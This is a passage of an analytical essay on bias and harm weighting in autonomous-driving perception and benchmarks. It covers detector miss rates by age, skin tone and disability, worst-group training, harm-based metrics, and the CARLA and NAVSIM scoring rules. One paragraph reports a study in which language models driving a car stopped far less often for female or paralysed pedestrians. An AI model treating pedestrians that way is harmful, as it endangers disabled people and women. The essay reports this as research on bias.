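To use this method on a pedestrian detector, a developer needs to know which people the detector serves badly. The evidence is clearest for children. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that the algorithms of the time did clearly worse on children than on adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight neural-network detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Annotators judged each pedestrian's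 age and gender by eye. In the current version of the paper, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors miss on average 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults.

Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels are children, but the margin of error on their miss rate is about four points, far smaller than the gap between children and adults. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, since children take up less of the image and detectors are worse at finding small objects. If they are right, sharper cameras might help children more than giving their errors extra weight in training would.

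The evidence on skin tone is weaker. The first version of Li and colleagues' paper reported that detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones, and King's College London publicised the result in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). Nearly all of that gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of about 30 points each, while the other six averaged 0.2 points. Both also missed exactly 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians, which may point to a data-processing error. In the current version, the average gap is 0.44 points and not statistically significant, and in dry weather YOLOX and RetinaNet each miss fewer than 4% of dark-skinned pedestrians.

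Other researchers have found a gap. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) reported in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* that average precision was 4 to 10 points lower for darker-skinned pedestrians. Their validation set contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, and they calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 and 4,000 respectively. They were somewhat reassured that the gap recurred across models and in the larger training set. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a detector on 1,000 images for each skin shade and also found that it recognised lighter-skinned people more reliably and with more confidence. The images came from FACET, a collection of general photographs, so the result may not apply to images from a car's cameras. Some detectors probably have a skin-tone gap, but the large gap reported in the 2023 headlines has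 not held up.

Darkness makes detectors worse for everyone, though not equally. In the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, detectors missed men and women about equally often by day (20.2% and 20.0%), but at night they missed 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women. The current version also finds that detectors miss women more often than men at night.

A pedestrian's orientation and which body parts are hidden also affect how often detectors miss them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. On average, the miss rate for people seen from the side was 6.3 percentage points higher than for people seen from behind, and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car. This is worrying because people crossing the road usually appear side-on. The miss rate rose by about 21 points when an obstacle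 or another person hid a hip, knee or ankle, as typically happens when a pedestrian is behind a parked car, compared with about 5 points for a hidden eye, ear or nose. An audit that grouped people only by age, gender and skin tone would not reveal either problem.

For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park, then trained seven detectors on the footage. The detector with the best overall score had an average precision of 72.2 out of 100 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without aids and 8.8 for people with canes. It often detected people with canes but labelled them as ordinary pedestrians. For a car, that mistake is much less dangerous than missing them, although it might lead the planner to expect them to walk faster than they do. The high score for wheelchairs is less reassuring than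 it looks, because the volunteers were graduate students sharing three wheelchairs, the camera was on a four-metre pole, and detectors trained on ordinary driving data have seen far fewer wheelchairs.

A car that detects a pedestrian may still treat them differently depending on who they are. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, gave language models 3,157 written traffic scenes in which a pedestrian intended to cross, and asked whether the car should stop. They added a detail about the person and asked again. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of scenes that didn't mention gender, 61% when the pedestrian was female, and 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. GPT-4o stopped almost every time. Disability was the most consistent source of differences across the models. Most of the models were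 small, though, and "paralysed" is an odd description of someone about to cross, so the models may have inferred that the person would stay put.

### Levelling down

Closing a gap that an audit has found can be the wrong goal, as Li and colleagues' results show. In one of their robustness checks, two of the detectors had these miss rates.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
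| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 points |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.5 points |

CSP has the smaller gap, but it is worse for both adults and children. A rule that treats equality as good in itself can favour making some people worse off even when nobody gains, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection.

Worst-group training handles this objection well, because it minimizes the worst-served group's error and ignores the gap between groups. It would choose Cascade R-CNN, since missing 26.6% of children is better than missing 50.4%. But it can't separate two models with the same worst-group error. If one model misses 2% of vehicles and 4% of pedestrians, and another misses 4% of each, the worst-group error is 4% for both. Minimax Pareto fairness, which Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro proposed in 2020, settles such cases. It first rules out any model that could do better for one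 group without doing worse for another, then picks the lowest worst-group error among the rest. In this example, it rules out the second model, because the first misses fewer vehicles and no more pedestrians.

Neither rule limits how much the other groups may lose when the worst group gains. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, added C/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples, because small groups tend to do worse on new data than in training. With C at 2, a group of 100 gets an extra 0.2 and a group of 10,000 gets 0.02, which gives small groups more weight in training. On Waterbirds with a strong L2 penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

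In 10,000 pictures with the same mix as the training data, the drop in average accuracy means 290 more mistakes. About 117 of those pictures would show waterbirds on land, the worst-served group, and the adjustment would prevent between 7 and 18 mistakes on them. It would therefore add about 300 mistakes on the other groups. That trade is worthwhile only if a mistake on the small group is at least 17 to 43 times as bad as one elsewhere, depending on how many the adjustment prevents. The ratio might be that high if the small group were children and the others were parked cars, but the training procedure has no information about what the groups represent.

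### Equal error and equal harm

Worst-group training usually compares groups by their error or loss, not by the harm they suffer. In the earlier example of 9,500 vehicles and 500 pedestrians, missing a pedestrian does five times as much harm as missing a vehicle. Detector C misses 3% of each group, while Detector D misses 4% of the vehicles and 1% of the pedestrians.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
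|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles | 285 | 380 |
| Missed pedestrians | 15 | 5 |
| Average error | 3% | 3.85% |
| Worst-group error | 3% | 4% |
| Total harm | 360 | 405 |
| Worst group's harm, per 100 members | 15 | 5 |

C has the lower average error, worst-group error and total harm. D is better only in the last row. C causes 15 units of harm per 100 pedestrians and 3 per 100 vehicles, while D causes 5 and 4. Ordinary group DRO would choose C, because D has a higher worst-group error, which falls on vehicles.

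To get the result in the last row, a developer can multiply each group's loss by its harm weight before taking the maximum, so that training minimises max(L_vehicles, 5 × L_pedestrians). The method then needs a harm weight but not a priority weight, because taking the maximum already gives priority to the group that suffers most.

As with maximin, that priority can be very strong. Choosing D adds 95 units of harm to vehicles to prevent 50 to pedestrians, which is justified only if harm to pedestrians gets a priority weight above 1.9. But the rule would still select D if D missed 14% of the vehicles, which would require a weight of about 21 to justify. Worst-group harm therefore seems more useful as a check on a detector than as the only goal of training. A developer could minimise total harm while limiting the harm per 100 members of any group.

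### Groups without labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and driving datasets rarely record a pedestrian's age, let alone disability. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies the case where nobody has the labels and a developer keeps retraining a model on data from the model's users. People whom the model serves badly tend to leave, so the next dataset contains fewer of them and average-loss training gives them even less weight.

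Suppose 80 of a service's 100 users belong to one group and 20 to another, and each group's error rate is 20% multiplied by the other group's share of the users. The larger group starts with an error rate of 4% and the smaller with 16%. If everyone who gets an error leaves, the smaller group's share falls from 20% to 17.9% after one round and 15.9% after two, and its error rate rises each time. Pedestrians near a robotaxi aren't its customers and can't leave the service, but a wheelchair user who has had a few near-misses might start avoiding the streets where robotaxis drive, which would also reduce wheelchair users' share of the data.

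Hashimoto and colleagues aimed to protect the worst-off group, in the spirit of Rawls, without knowing who is in it. One simple way is to set a minimum group size. To protect every group that makes up at least 10% of the data, a developer can minimise the average loss on the 10% of examples with the highest loss, because no group that large can have a higher average loss. But those examples also include mislabelled ones and people no camera could have made out. Sagawa and colleagues warn that guarding against too broad a range of possibilities can produce overly pessimistic models. They also report that group DRO can work well with imperfect group labels, so rough labels may be better than none.

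Many groups that matter on the road make up far less than 10% of the data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes*, Katare, Solans Noguero and colleagues (2024) count 1,934 annotations of children in nuScenes, or 0.28% of the total, and 2,281 of people using personal mobility devices, or 0.33%. Adult pedestrians make up 21.61%. There are fewer different children than annotations of children, because the same child can appear in many successive frames. Protecting a group of that size without group labels would mean training on the worst 0.3% of examples, and mislabeled examples could easily make up much of that 0.3%.

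### Groups too small to measure

Even with perfect labels, a small sample can hide a gap. Li and colleagues report that three of the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rain, and suggest that rain may slightly reduce bias. But the average gap across all eight detectors was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 children. The gap in those three detectors probably stopped being significant because the sample included too few children.

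Small samples can also make a well-served group look neglected. If a detector really misses 5% of every group and is tested on ten groups of 20 people each, there is a 54% chance that at least one group will show a miss rate of 15% or more. Worst-group training that relied on such figures would give extra weight to a group whose high miss rate was due to chance. The problem gets worse as developers divide people more finely, for example into older women with canes at night.

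The audits also leave out many of the people detectors are most likely to miss. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, because annotators can't reliably judge the age of a distant or hidden figure. Wilson and colleagues kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Both restrictions make the labels more trustworthy, but the audits therefore don't measure the gaps among people who are further away or partly hidden.

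Merging small groups gives steadier figures but can hide the problem the developer was looking for. Liu and colleagues' detectors scored well on wheelchair users and badly on cane users, and a single group for everyone with a mobility aid would hide that difference. Collecting more examples is slower but avoids this problem. Staged filming like theirs can produce thousands of images in a day, though footage of people who use the aids in everyday life would be better evidence of how well a detector will work for them.

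## Scoring detectors by the injuries their misses could cause

Benchmark designers also merge some groups of people and leave others out, and these choices affect the ranking of every detector tested on the benchmark.

### The class list as a set of weights

The nuScenes benchmark counts a detection as correct if the centre of the predicted box is close enough to the centre of a real object of the same class. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the benchmark calculates each class's average precision at four distance limits from 0.5 to 4 metres, then takes the mean over the limits and over ten classes. Within a class, every object adds the same amount to recall, wherever it is.

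*nuScenes* has ten classes, and each makes up a tenth of the score. Three are vulnerable road users (pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles), five are vehicles, and the other two are traffic cones and barriers, which together count twice as much as pedestrians. Each object is weighted roughly by the inverse of its class's frequency, as in the weights described earlier. Wheelchairs and strollers have a weight of zero, because the designers removed classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations. They also merged adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class. If they had kept the four separate, people on foot would make up 4 of 13 classes, or 31% of the score instead of 10%.

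Waymo's *3D Detection* challenge averages its scores for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians equally, so vulnerable road users account for two thirds of the weight. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), the older KITTI benchmark had no overall score, and most papers compared detectors only on cars of medium difficulty, which left out cyclists and pedestrians.

Two early detectors on nuScenes show how much the list matters. PointPillars uses a laser scanner and MonoDIS uses cameras.

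| Average precision | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Pedestrian | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| Bicycle | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| Motorcycle | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| Traffic cone | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| Barrier | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| Mean of all ten classes | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| Mean without cones and barriers | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Mean of car, pedestrian and bicycle | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Mean of pedestrian, bicycle and motorcycle | 29.4 | 30.2 |

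PointPillars and MonoDIS are tied on the official mean, although PointPillars is far better at detecting pedestrians. PointPillars leads clearly without the cones and barriers, or with three classes similar to Waymo's, but MonoDIS is slightly ahead if only vulnerable road users count. Even the comparison on vulnerable road users is a poor guide to who would be hurt. PointPillars's score for bicycles rose from about 1 to 30 on another part of the data when the test covered only bicycles on roads and pavements, probably because many of the others were parked and partly hidden.

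Many researchers instead rank detectors by the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of the score is mean average precision, and the other half measures errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of detected objects. Average precision on pedestrians determines only 5% of the total.

### Urgency multiplied by injury

*EPSM*, from the University of Tübingen, replaces these accidental weights with an estimate of harm. It scores every object from 0 to 1 on criticality (how urgently the car needs to detect it) and on severity (how bad a collision would be). The weight of a miss is the product of the two scores.

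For a vehicle on a collision course, criticality depends on the time to collision, *t*, in seconds:

1 / (1 + e^(3(*t* − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half and 0.01 at four. Similar terms cover near-misses and vehicles behind the car, and the criticality is the highest of these values. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, so they get a criticality of 1 anywhere within the distance they could cover in four seconds, which is 5 to 6 metres at walking pace. As the paper defines it, this distance doesn't depend on the car's speed, and it is zero for someone standing still.

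The severity for a pedestrian comes from a statistical model of real crashes, in which V is the car's speed and A the pedestrian's age:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012V² − 0.0525A))

probability of serious injury = 1 / (1 + e^(2.9893 − 0.0013V² − 0.0286A))

The paper doesn't give the unit of speed, but km/h fits the evidence best. With V in km/h, death is 3.4 times as likely at 65 as at 50 for people aged 70, and 6.6 times as likely for people aged 30. The WHO figure for the same increase in speed is 4.5. At 50 km/h, the formulas give these results.

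| Age | Probability of death | Probability of serious injury | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 2.9% | 75% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 19.5% | 91% | 0.72 |

The 70-year-old is almost seven times as likely to die as the 30-year-old but has only 1.2 times the severity, because the probability of death doesn't affect severity until it exceeds 50%. That happens at about 61 km/h for the 70-year-old and 74 km/h for the 30-year-old. Below those speeds, severity is 0.8 times the probability of serious injury.

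The formula also makes missing a child less serious than missing an adult. This may be an artefact, because a model in which risk rises steadily with age cannot represent greater fragility in both the very young and the very old. A developer who wanted to protect children would have to check this before using the formula. There are legal objections to weights that depend on age, and most driving datasets don't record age. Entering the same age for everyone avoids both problems and gives a harm weight for a typical pedestrian.

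For people in vehicles, *EPSM* uses a different crash model, which depends on the speed and direction of impact but not on age. It also converts probabilities into severity differently. A 50% chance of serious injury gives a severity of 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for an occupant. At 75% the figures are 0.6 and 0.5, and at 100% both are 0.8. The two crash models may define serious injury differently, which could explain part of the gap. If they don't, the conversion gives pedestrians a priority weight of up to 2, and the paper gives no reason for it.

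To get a single score, *EPSM* multiplies the worst miss by 16 and the second worst by 4:

score = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here *c* is an object's criticality and *w* is the weight of missing it, which has to be 0 for objects the detector found. (The paper puts the weights in increasing order, but the worst miss gets the factor of 16 only if they are in decreasing order.) The factors are large because one dangerous miss can matter more than several good detections. That seems right, but the paper does not derive the values 16 and 4.

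If a detector misses only the 30-year-old pedestrian in a scene with ten objects of criticality 1, it scores 0.66. It would score 0.94 without the factors of 16 and 4, and 0.40 if the pedestrian were the only critical object. The car is equally likely to hit the pedestrian in each case, but the nine other detections raise the score. On the paper's five-level scale, 0.66 is "good", with a low risk of bodywork damage, even though a collision would have a 75% chance of seriously injuring someone.

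This part of the score covers only real objects, so false alarms don't lower it. A detector that reported people everywhere could get a perfect score on this part.

*EPSM* tested its score on simulated sensors in 159 accident scenarios. In one scenario, the sensors failed to detect a car approaching an intersection from the left. The score for objects fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The score can therefore reveal a danger that standard metrics don't show. Because the sensors were simulated, the tests don't rank real detectors.

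### When one missed cyclist sets the score to zero

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a stricter metric from the same university, which first appeared in 2020. For each undetected object, they predict whether it could come within a safety distance of the car in the time the car needs to brake. If so, they estimate the speed of impact and whether the car would hit a vulnerable road user or another vehicle. They then multiply the frame's whole score by one of four numbers, chosen according to the worst such collision in the frame.

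| Likely result of the collision | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 |

In one street scene from KITTI, with speeds increased to cause a collision, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections. Its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. Its injury-based score was 0 because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist whom the car would probably have killed.

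A multiplier of zero means that no number of correct detections can make up for a probable death, which may appeal to people who refuse to weigh lives against convenience. But a detector gets 0 whether it misses one cyclist or five in the same frame, so the metric can't show that missing one is better. Volk and colleagues chose the other multipliers mainly by dividing the range from 0 to 1 among the levels. Both papers divide final scores into five bands but label them differently. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 is "good" in the older paper and "bad" in *EPSM*, although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries.

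### Scores for how near a crash is

*EPSM* and the metric of Volk and colleagues both account for who would be hurt. Most other consequence-based metrics only measure how near a crash is, or how an error would change the car's driving.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake or steer. If the car is closing on an object at speed *v*, the object is at distance *R* and the system takes *r* seconds to react, the required braking is

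*v*² / (2(*R* − *vr*))

A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake at 2.9 m/s² to avoid hitting a stationary object 20 metres ahead. If the object is only 10 metres ahead, the car must brake at 7.1 m/s², which the paper classes as imminent danger. The score for a missed object is the hardest braking it would have required at any moment. False alarms get a separate score, the total speed the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. In one example, a phantom object that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by a total of 7.2 metres per second.

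These are physical quantities that an engineer can check, and they reflect the consequences of false alarms, which *EPSM* leaves out. But a child and a parked lorry at the same distance require the same braking and get the same score. The published results cover only cars and trucks.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* adds a test of whether the predicted box covers the side of the object that faces the car. If the back of a lorry is 20 metres away, a box that puts it at 21 metres is more dangerous than one that puts it at 19, though both are wrong by a metre. Its score, NDS-USC, averages NDS and this coverage measure. The score concerns the shape and position of boxes and does not account for how easily the person or vehicle inside could be harmed.

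Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, use a planner to judge the detector. They trained a neural network on human driving to predict where a car will go next, given the objects around it. They run it once with the real objects and once with the detector's output, then measure how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. Suppose the planner gives stopping a probability of 90% with the real objects, but only 10% with the detector's output. The divergence is

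0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

The divergence is the same whether the detector missed a pedestrian or an empty pushchair. An error that doesn't change the plan adds nothing to it, and Philion and colleagues concede that this can be a drawback for robotaxis, which need to detect people on the pavement. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) makes a related criticism. In its example, phantom objects near the car hardly changed its planned behaviour but greatly changed the costs the planner had calculated, and the error barely affected the divergence.

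Philion and colleagues also took 75 scenes where their planner-based metric disagreed with NDS and asked people which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. People agreed with the planner-based metric in 79% of 730 responses. This is good evidence that context matters, but weak evidence about danger to pedestrians. The survey named the car Herbie so that people would empathise with it, and some comments suggest that not everyone understood the task.

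### How far the rankings move

Volk and colleagues compared three image-based detectors on KITTI and in simulated scenarios, including a motorway.

| Detector | KITTI, mean average precision | KITTI, safety score | Motorway, mean average precision | Motorway, safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Faster-RCNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

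On KITTI, YOLOv3 moves ahead of Faster-RCNN by only 0.02. On the motorway, RRC goes from last to first. It found only 4% of the objects there, but according to Volk and colleagues, these included the ones most relevant to avoiding a collision. All three motorway scores are still in the lowest band, which indicates a high risk of death.

Rankings by the planner-based metric differ from rankings by mean average precision mainly among good detectors. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied the planner-based metric to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. Its rank correlation with mean average precision was 0.93 overall but only 0.47 among the competitive entries, the ones a developer would choose between.

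A planner-based score can rank detectors differently without ranking them better. Guo and colleagues found that MonoDIS's mean average precision fell from 0.30 overall to 0.08 at night, while its planner-based score improved. They suggest that planning may be easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. A developer who looked only at the planner-based score could conclude that the detector was safer at night, even though it was much worse at detecting objects.

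The ranking of detectors in Kaul and colleagues' results depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For cars in the nuScenes dataset, the detector BEVFusion had 919 critical misses and 454 critical false alarms, while the pipeline AB3DMOT had 696 and 4,816. AB3DMOT had 223 fewer critical misses but 4,362 more critical false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a critical miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a critical false alarm. Kaul and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately and leave that judgement to the user.

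Kaul and colleagues' counts also depend heavily on which errors they treat as possible collisions. Their main check allows for any moderate change of speed or direction, and counts 98% of the misses as critical. A tighter check, which assumes one predicted path for each vehicle, counts only 2%, reducing the total across all the detectors from 2,946 to 47. The first figure is clearly too high, since about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. The second may leave out collisions that would happen if somebody turned. They recommend their metrics for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying that a car is safe.

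Researchers can test the metrics themselves in simulated driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and compared their scores with the number of collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* reports a similar comparison from an earlier study by the same group. The table gives each correlation without its sign.

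| Score | Schreier and colleagues | *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted towards near objects | 0.955 | – |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |

Weighting objects by how near they are did better than the planner-based measure, which was simpler than the one Philion and colleagues proposed. But with 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.97, so chance could account for the small differences. The detectors also came from only eight designs, each at two stages of training, and all used the same planner. Weighting by distance also made the score a worse guide to overall driving performance, which includes finishing the route.

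*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* also changed the training of SparseDrive, a system that both detects objects and plans a path, to put more emphasis on the near side of each object. On average over ten training runs, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the standard score, NDS, fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer choosing by NDS would have kept the less safe original version.

These comparisons support giving more weight to errors that could lead to a crash. They can't show whether a severity of 0.60 or a factor of 16 is right, because they count all collisions equally. Testing those numbers would require simulations that also record who was hit and at what speed.

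## Driving scores and crash records

Some simulated tests record who was hit. They score a whole driving system on how it drives, so their designers have to decide how many points to deduct for each kind of collision.

### The price of a collision in CARLA

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard where researchers compare their systems. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current scoring formula. The score for a route is the percentage of the route the car completes, divided by 1 plus the sum of its penalties. Hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to that sum, hitting another vehicle 0.70, hitting a static object 0.60 and running a red light 0.40. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 100/(1 + 1.0), or 50.

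Two earlier versions, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, instead multiply the score by 0.50 for each pedestrian the car hits and by 0.60 for each vehicle it hits. The table gives the score for a car that completes its route.

| What the car does | Version 2.1 | Versions 1.0 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits one pedestrian | 50 | 50 |
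| Hits one vehicle | 59 | 60 |
| Hits one static object | 62.5 | 65 |
| Runs two red lights | 56 | 49 |
| Hits two vehicles | 42 | 36 |
| Hits two pedestrians | 33 | 25 |
| Hits ten pedestrians | 9 | 0.1 |

In every version, hitting two vehicles lowers the driving score more than hitting one pedestrian does. In the older versions, running two red lights also lowers it more than hitting one pedestrian does, even if the road is empty when the lights are run.

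In version 2.1, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 1.43 times the penalty for hitting a vehicle. An engineer who applied that ratio to the two detectors in the opening example would choose Detector A, which misses five times as many pedestrians as B. The comparison is loose, since most misses don't end in a collision. There is some reason for a low ratio, because crashes between vehicles also kill people. But the penalty is the same at any speed, so scraping a parked van gets the same penalty as a fatal side impact. The list of penalties also has no separate entry for cyclists or motorcyclists.

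Each further collision on a route lowers the score by less than the one before. Under version 2.1, hitting a first pedestrian takes off 50 points, a second 17 and a third 8, while running a single red light on an otherwise clean route takes off 29. This makes the score more useful for telling bad systems apart, since ten collisions no longer bring it almost to zero, but it also means that hitting someone lowers the score only slightly if the system is already driving badly.

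In version 2.1, driving too slowly can lower a car's score more than hitting a pedestrian. The penalty for driving more slowly than nearby traffic is up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route. A car that gets the full penalty throughout scores 38, compared with 50 for a car that keeps up with traffic and hits a pedestrian. Version 1.0 had no penalty for slow driving.

Stopping for good can also lower the score more than hitting a pedestrian does. A car that drives faultlessly for 45% of the route and then gets stuck scores 45, again less than 50. Usually a car can wait for the pedestrian to cross, carry on and score 100, so the formula doesn't reward hitting the pedestrian when there is an easy alternative. The trade-off matters more when a developer is choosing between a bold version of a system and a hesitant one that often gets stuck.

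### NAVSIM's zero

NAVSIM is a benchmark that simulates the next four seconds of a car's planned path in recorded traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that the score falls to zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle. Hitting one static object, such as a traffic cone, halves the score. The rest of the score is a weighted average, with weights of five for keeping a safe time gap, five for progress and two for comfort.

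Within a single scene, this rule avoids CARLA's problem with stopping. A car that waits safely when it could have moved loses the five parts for progress but still scores 7/12, or 58%, while a car that hits someone scores zero.

But the zero is the same whichever kind of road user the car hits. Dauner and colleagues call vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles all "vulnerable agents", which is much broader than the usual meaning of vulnerable road user. The score is also zero if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. A car that puts a wheel on an empty verge to avoid a child therefore scores the same as one that hits the child.

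NAVSIM counts only collisions that it classifies as the car's fault. This is reasonable in a simulation where the recorded traffic can't react, because a following driver who would have braked in reality may run into the car. But a needless hard stop then loses the car only some points for comfort and progress, although such stops have injured motorcyclists and cyclists on real roads. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that automated vehicles should do better than human drivers both on the crashes they cause and on all crashes, whoever is to blame.

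The zero for a collision also has much less effect once scores are averaged over many scenes. Human drivers had no at-fault collisions in NAVSIM's training scenes, which its designers had filtered to remove most scenes where the human scored badly. They still scored only 94.9 out of 100, mainly because they covered 88% of the distance that a planning program estimated they could safely have covered. A system that hit somebody in one scene out of twenty and scored 100 in the rest would average 95.

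### Were these ever moral weights?

The designers of these benchmarks could reply that they never meant the numbers as moral weights. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and CARLA presents its score as a way to rank entrants. Mild penalties also make it easier to measure progress. If one collision with a pedestrian reduced a route's score to zero, weak systems would all score close to zero, and their developers would find it hard to tell which changes were helping. CARLA also reports how often each kind of infraction occurs per kilometre, so anyone concerned about pedestrians can check the rate of collisions with them.

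This is a fair defence of the benchmark as a research tool, but a weaker defence of the ranking. CARLA describes the penalties as based on severity, which encourages people to read them as judgements of how bad each event is. Researchers who compete on a score will also tend to keep changes that raise it.

Scoring formulas can also move between benchmarks and the planners that steer cars. NAVSIM's formula comes from PDM-Closed, the planner that won a 2023 competition. PDM-Closed scores 15 possible paths, which combine five speeds with three positions in the lane. In a planner, the penalties help determine where the car goes. If all 15 paths led to an at-fault collision with a road user, a planner using NAVSIM's rule would score them all at zero, so the scores would not favour hitting a lorry over hitting a cyclist.

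Raising the penalty for hitting a pedestrian would help only up to a point, because scores are averaged over routes and even a fatal collision can lose a system no more than the points for one route. Suppose System E finishes all 100 CARLA routes but hits a pedestrian on ten of them, while System F never hits anything but gets stuck 60% of the way along 20 routes. E scores 95 and F scores 92. Raising the pedestrian penalty from 1 to anything above 4 would put F ahead. But if F got stuck on 30 routes, it would score 88, and no penalty would be high enough, because E scores 100 on its other 90 routes and so can't average below 90.

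A leaderboard could avoid this by setting a maximum rate of pedestrian collisions and ranking only the systems that stay below it. The designers would still have to choose the maximum, but a collision rate is easier to argue about than a coefficient of 1.0.

### Injury crashes on real roads

A working fleet's crash record is evidence of who gets hurt, whatever weights its developers used. The largest record comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same parts of its five main cities. The comparison leaves out motorways and counts crashes regardless of fault. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

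| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| A cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| A motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |
| All other crash types | about 159 | about 823 | 81% | 77–84% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three from Waymo's totals. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the benchmark. Police records miss many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises the benchmark, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reductions would still be about 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists.

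Waymo doesn't publish an injury rate for its passengers. The federal crash reports it relies on give only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt or where they were. The nearest substitute is the rate of airbag deployments. Airbags in Waymo's cars deployed 0.05 times per million miles, 95% below the human benchmark of 1.06. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed occurred 0.29 times per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 1.61.

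Subtracting one rate from the other gives the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed only in another vehicle, which fell by roughly 56%, from about 0.55 to 0.24 per million miles. People in other vehicles therefore seem to benefit less than people inside the robotaxi, although both groups are better off. This may be partly because other drivers still run into Waymo's cars from behind. Rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%, the smallest reduction for any type, while injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%.

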